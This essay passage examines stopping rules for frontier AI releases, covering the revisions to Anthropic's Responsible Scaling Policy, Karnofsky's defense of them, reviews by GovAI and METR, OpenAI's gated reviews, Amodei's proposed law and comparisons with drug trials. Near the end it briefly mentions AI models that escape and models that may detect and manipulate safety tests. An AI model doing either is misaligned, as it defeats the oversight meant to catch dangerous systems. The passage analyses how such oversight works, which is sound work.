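In the running example, the developer's limit for releasing a finished model is a 7.5% chance of serious harm, or 8.75% if it counts half of the training cost as a reason to release. A rule written before training can remove the extra 1.25 points. The rule won't lower the limit to the 5% that applied before training, because the developer knows the money will already be spent when the rule applies.

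The developer also needs a reason to follow the rule. If it would bear only $5 billion of the damage, it gains $0.5 billion by releasing a model with a 20% chance of harm. It will then shelve the model only if breaking its promise would cost more than $0.5 billion in fines, lost customers or resignations.

A vague stopping rule changes very little, because the people who paid for the model will decide what a phrase like "too dangerous" means. A useful rule specifies the test, the result that counts as a failure, who judges it and how many attempts are allowed. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck, and the team can run the test three times and report the best result, the chance of passing rises to 66%.

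### Rules and gates in ordinary companies

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) compared several remedies for escalation. Participants were responsible for a business decision that had gone badly and then had to decide how much more to invest. Three remedies reduced their commitment. The first was to set a minimum target in advance and change policy if the product missed it. The second was to make a bad result less threatening to the person responsible, and the third was to judge people on how they had made the decision instead of how it turned out. The second remedy seems to conflict with Dunegan and colleagues' finding that reassured employees were more likely to continue.

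In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin found that the managers they studied tended to stay committed to a new product after learning that it was failing, and that better information at that point did little to help. Committing to a stopping rule before the launch helped, as did giving the decision to someone who had not made the original decision.

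Someone new to the project can judge it afresh but, like the new executives at banks, may have other reasons for their decision. A rule keeps the original standard, but the original team usually interprets it. A developer can combine the two remedies by writing the limit before training and asking someone else to apply it.

These studies concerned products that were failing commercially, and a manager can't easily dispute sales figures. The chance that a model will cause serious harm is an estimate, and experts can disagree about it by a factor of ten, so a rule based on such an estimate leaves much more room for interpretation.

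Many companies build stopping rules into a stage-gate process, which divides a project into stages and puts a review, or gate, before each one. At a gate, managers can approve the next stage or end the project. Klingebiel and Esser warn in *Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020) that commitment to a project can escalate even with gates, which companies adopt partly to prevent this.

Robert Cooper, who developed the stage-gate method, complained in *The Stage-Gate Idea-to-Launch Process* (2008) that many gates rarely stop a project. Only about a third of companies had rigorous gates all the way to launch. One manager compared projects to express trains, which slow down at stations but never stop before the end of the line. One maker of communications equipment added projects to its financial forecast as soon as they passed the first gate. Nobody could then cancel a project without missing the forecast,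 so the later gates were a formality.

The same thing can happen to a frontier developer that counts on revenue from its next model when it signs contracts for computing power. It may review the model carefully after training, but it effectively committed to release when it signed those contracts. For the review to be able to stop a release, the developer would have to plan for the possibility that the model never goes on sale.

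### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first policy of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

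The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Each threshold required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model was about to reach a threshold and the next level of safeguards wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until it was. Anthropic therefore set the conditions for stopping before it had spent the money on those models.

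The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception, saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

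The company also changed the rule's details several times:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three, and a written argument instead of tests specified in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
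| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic removes the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

Some of these changes had good reasons. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Tests specified years in advance can also miss new dangers or flag something harmless. But each change also gave the company more discretion when making a decision, which a stopping rule is supposed to limit.

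The change of May 2025 shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. That month, Anthropic exempted itself from protecting its model's weights against sophisticated insiders, and then put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. The company argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the model's restrictions, so a few employees capable of theft made little difference. That may well be right. According to Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, stopping such insiders would also have been unrealistic in the time available.

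By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to apply another threshold, for models that could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, including that threshold.

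Anthropic explained the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards, including protecting model weights from theft by states, went into the second group.

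In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskier ones that only its staff use. It also set up a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. It has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards.

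### "An enormous amount of pressure"

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. When version 3.0 came out, he published a personal defense of it. He wrote that under the old rule, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, because it would have had to pause or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and he described similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to be rid of the pressure.

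The higher thresholds were so burdensome because nobody knew how to meet their requirements. People at Anthropic understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed programs. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities covered by these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down just as much.

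Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it couldn't show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that pauses as soon as it can't prove safety may therefore go a long time without being able to justify the pause to others. Karnofsky expected outsiders to think it had raised a false alarm, while competitors recruited its investors and staff.

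He did credit the old rule with a partial success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, researchers, engineers and the staff who deal with customers all had to work on blocking attempts to get help with weapons, and he believes Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved the same protection. But he was "pretty uncertain" whether the goal had been worth the effort. He concluded that such rules work best when the target is ambitious but achievable, because a team will try to reach a hard target if it can, but if the target is impossible it can only hope that the rule never applies.

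Karnofsky was defending a change he had spent a year pushing for, so his account of the old rule's faults supports his own case. It is still the most direct testimony available from inside an AI developer about how a stopping rule affects the people who apply it. Anthropic's note of February 10, written before the change, makes his account more credible, because the company was then relying on judgments it admitted were subjective.

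### How a strict rule puts pressure on the evidence

The running example shows where such pressure comes from. Suppose the developer promises to shelve any model with a 5% or higher chance of serious harm. Release is worth $0.5 billion to the developer if the estimated chance is just below 5%, but it gets nothing if the estimate is 5% or higher. Lowering the estimate from 5.1% to 4.9% is therefore worth $0.5 billion, though no test of a frontier model is precise enough to distinguish the two.

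If the developer had set the limit at 7.5%, release at the limit would be worth nothing to it, so nobody would gain from shading the estimate. If the limit were society's 0.75%, moving the estimate from just above the limit to just below it would be worth $1.35 billion to the developer. A rule that protects outsiders better therefore gives the developer a stronger reason to get the estimate just under the limit.

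This can happen without anyone lying. Staff can prefer the test on which the model does worse at dangerous tasks, stop looking for hidden abilities a little early, or redefine a threshold that the model is about to reach, and each choice may be defensible. Participants in a study by Schultze and colleagues interpreted information about their own decisions too favorably, and some bank lenders apparently resisted lowering a borrower's risk rating because they wanted to avoid closer supervision.

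OpenAI's Astra is the best counterexample. After paying to train the model, OpenAI publicly declared that it had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking, but this led to a delay of only about four weeks. OpenAI could build the safeguards, as Anthropic could with its ASL-3 protections, so the case fits Karnofsky's view that people respond honestly to achievable targets. It doesn't show what OpenAI would have found if the Critical level had meant shelving Astra for two years.

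In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. A revision after a serious incident can make the rules stricter, and OpenAI had just learned a good deal about how its models escape. Still, both leading developers revised their stopping rules in the year when the rules began to apply to their best models.

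### GovAI's reply

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but came to view it more favorably after studying it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger others had already created. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about real constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow.

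Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have attracted attention and perhaps regulators. If Anthropic instead acknowledges a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies going ahead, it will attract much less attention. A real pause would also have shown the world that the company thought the danger was serious. However, they had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they think less was lost than some critics do.

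Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. Either would have required little sacrifice. They argue that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that would stop every company.

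Karnofsky's testimony can support a different conclusion from the one he drew. If a costly rule puts pressure on the people who assess a model, a company can remove the cost, as Anthropic did, or have people without that pressure do the assessment. Karnofsky objected to relying on outsiders on practical grounds, writing that no established organization did this work and that many candidates had social ties to Anthropic's staff, who might also become their donors. Those problems are a reason to build such organizations quickly, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic could do more to support that effort.

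### What Anthropic's policy now requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines by their effect on AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

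Neither commitment covers a close race with a rival whose precautions are weak or unknown. Tan's two-developer model describes this situation, and it is where a promise would be most useful to everyone else. Outside the two commitments, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

Deciding whether a model counts as highly capable is also hard. A model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the speed of progress and looks likely to continue doing so. Anthropic illustrates the second test with a baseline of a ninefold gain from a year's improvements in computing and algorithms, so doubling the speed would mean a gain of about 81-fold in a year.

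In July Anthropic decided that a steady pace of progress would not meet its threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. For example, if AI kept the yearly gain at ninefold when it would otherwise have fallen to threefold, AI would account for half of the progress, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one, but the model would still be below the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and it acknowledges that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

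Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Otherwise, a review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risk well enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the case for proceeding depends heavily on risks that other companies already create.

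That last requirement could recreate the old problem on a smaller scale, because executives can avoid a board vote by not relying on the comparison with rivals. But a board vote is far less burdensome than a pause of several years, so the temptation to avoid it is much weaker.

### METR's review of the new reports

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer forced a pause. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, was an early test of that prediction. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

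METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because it thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

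So an honest reporting system doesn't by itself produce good evidence. The evidence may be weak because nobody has a reliable way to establish a model's aims. Incentives that remained after the policy changed may also have weakened it, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and a finding of high risk would still have been expensive. We can't tell from METR's review how much each of these contributed.

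In its policy, Anthropic expects that a developer's early case for safety may rest on what its models can't do, that this argument will fail first, and that the developer will need other evidence as risk becomes harder to rule out. In METR's view, Anthropic's case still rested mostly on that argument in July, and its models have become stronger since. Someone who read only the public report would have had too favorable a view of the monitoring, which is a reason to give outsiders more than the published version.

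### Reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI has moved toward gates at several points in a model's life cycle. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that airlines and nuclear operators use, but it treats this as an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings unfamiliar behavior.

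In November, OpenAI set out three stages for its models. During research, it keeps models in closed test environments. When its own staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. When outsiders get access, it adds protections against misuse. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

The review before staff use is better than a single check before launch, because a model can do harm, and earn back much of its cost, without ever going on sale. The documents for reinforcement learning also come before part of the spending, but by then the developer has already paid for pre-training, so a refusal means giving up an expensive, half-finished model. Garland and Conlon found that closeness to completion strongly influences such decisions about whether to continue a project.

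A further gate before pre-training would catch some doubtful projects at almost no cost, though with weaker evidence. Reviewers could write down what results the finished model must achieve, so that later reviewers could judge it against a standard set before the money was spent. Without such a standard, people who know how much the company has spent decide afresh at each review.

### Amodei's proposed law

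On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei asked Congress for legal gates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a way of pacing the frontier as a whole. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for deciding this.

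He suggests that the government could pace AI development either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until their safety has improved to match. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. A federal center could decide when a pause was necessary.

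This is close to the promise that Anthropic removed in February, but it would bind every American developer. It answers the objection about rivals, at least within the United States, and it is the sort of campaigning that Williams and Freund had asked for. It would also bring back the incentive to give low estimates of a model's abilities, this time at every company. The scheme therefore needs mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators, because the blocking rule would be only as good as the evidence the government received.

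A legal threshold can be too high to matter. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would have blocked only models threatening more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Any such limit also needs to specify a probability. In the running example, serious harm would cost $200 billion, far above the limit, so the dispute would be about whether a 1% chance of it counts as a threat.

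*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a speed limit, under which a significantly more powerful model could not help build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. A fixed wait applies whatever the tests find, so staff gain little by reading the results generously, although they could still argue that a model isn't significantly more powerful. Its weakness is that it requires nothing further once the time is up, so a company could use the model on day 15 with its doubts unresolved.

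Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model by at least six weeks and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved pre-training from November to January, before most of the spending, though some other reports described this as a delayed release. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise, but it didn't alarm investors.

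Two other decisions in the same essay are utilization decisions, made after Anthropic had paid to train the models. The company had held back the general release of new frontier models because the filters that detect misuse weren't good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. In both cases, though, Anthropic was waiting for a safeguard that it expected to finish.

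Critics doubt that Anthropic's standards are high enough to be worth making compulsory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls them "still woefully inadequate" and thinks that by competing at the frontier Anthropic also draws other companies into the race. He agrees with Amodei that complying with a new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to set stricter rules. He adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

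### How drug companies give up

Drug development has stopping rules, outside reviewers and a regulator with the power to refuse, and companies often abandon products after spending heavily on them. According to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), 57.8% of drugs that entered Phase III, the last and largest stage of human testing, advanced to an application for US approval, and regulators approved 90.6% of the applications. About 52 of every 100 drugs that entered Phase III therefore reached the market.

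Companies therefore make most of the refusals themselves. They know roughly what evidence the regulator will want, and a drug that fails its trial has little value because nobody may sell it without approval. In the running example, this means the law has reduced V to almost nothing, so the money already spent creates little pressure to go ahead. The developer of an AI model that fails a safety test can usually still sell it.

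Pfizer's torcetrapib, a drug for raising "good" cholesterol, shows how quickly a stopping rule set in advance can end a project. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on it, more than the training run in the running example costs. In December 2006, only days after Pfizer's chief executive had praised the drug to investors, an independent board monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients found that 82 of those taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The difference crossed a limit that the trial's designers had fixed beforehand, and Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug at once.

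Pfizer's executives could not slant that evidence. In such a trial, the company doesn't see which group is doing worse while the results come in, and the monitoring board has no product to defend. AI developers could copy this by registering their tests, and the scores that would count as failing, with an outside body before training, then letting outsiders run the tests and see the results first. Embedded evaluators would provide some of this independence, but they would still depend on the company for access to the model.

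The high failure rate is weaker evidence that companies will give up a dangerous but valuable product. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development and Publication of Trial Results* (2016), by Hwang and colleagues, covers 640 drugs in late-stage trials. Of the 344 that failed, 57% didn't work well enough, 22% failed for commercial reasons and only 17% failed because of safety concerns. Most of these companies were giving up a product that worked poorly, as Meta did when it dropped its weak model Behemoth.

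Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a closer match for a strong but dangerous model. US regulators approved it in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting people's hearts. It kept selling Vioxx, which brought in about $2.5 billion a year, until September 2004, when a comparison with a placebo clearly showed the danger. Merck did eventually stop, but for four years the commercial stakes had affected how it explained the evidence, and the regulator hadn't forced a withdrawal.

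Small drug companies also find it harder to stop a project. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein compared young firms with few products to large established ones. The young firms were more likely to move a cancer drug from phase 1 to phase 2 trials, and then had worse results in phase 2. The pattern was strongest among young firms with plenty of cash, which suggests that managers carried on because they had no other project. An AI developer that depends entirely on one model is in much the same position.

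The comparison with drug trials fails most clearly on measurement. If a side effect strikes 0.75% of patients, a trial of 400 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. Developers can't release a model 400 times and count the catastrophes. Testers have to infer the chance of one from what the model does in artificial situations, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate those tests, which a drug can't do.

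A drug company also has a patent, which usually gives it years of protected sales after a long trial, while a frontier model may lose its lead in months. The drug company gets no benefit from an unapproved drug, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own research. To reduce V as drug regulation does, a law would therefore have to cover internal use as well as public sales.
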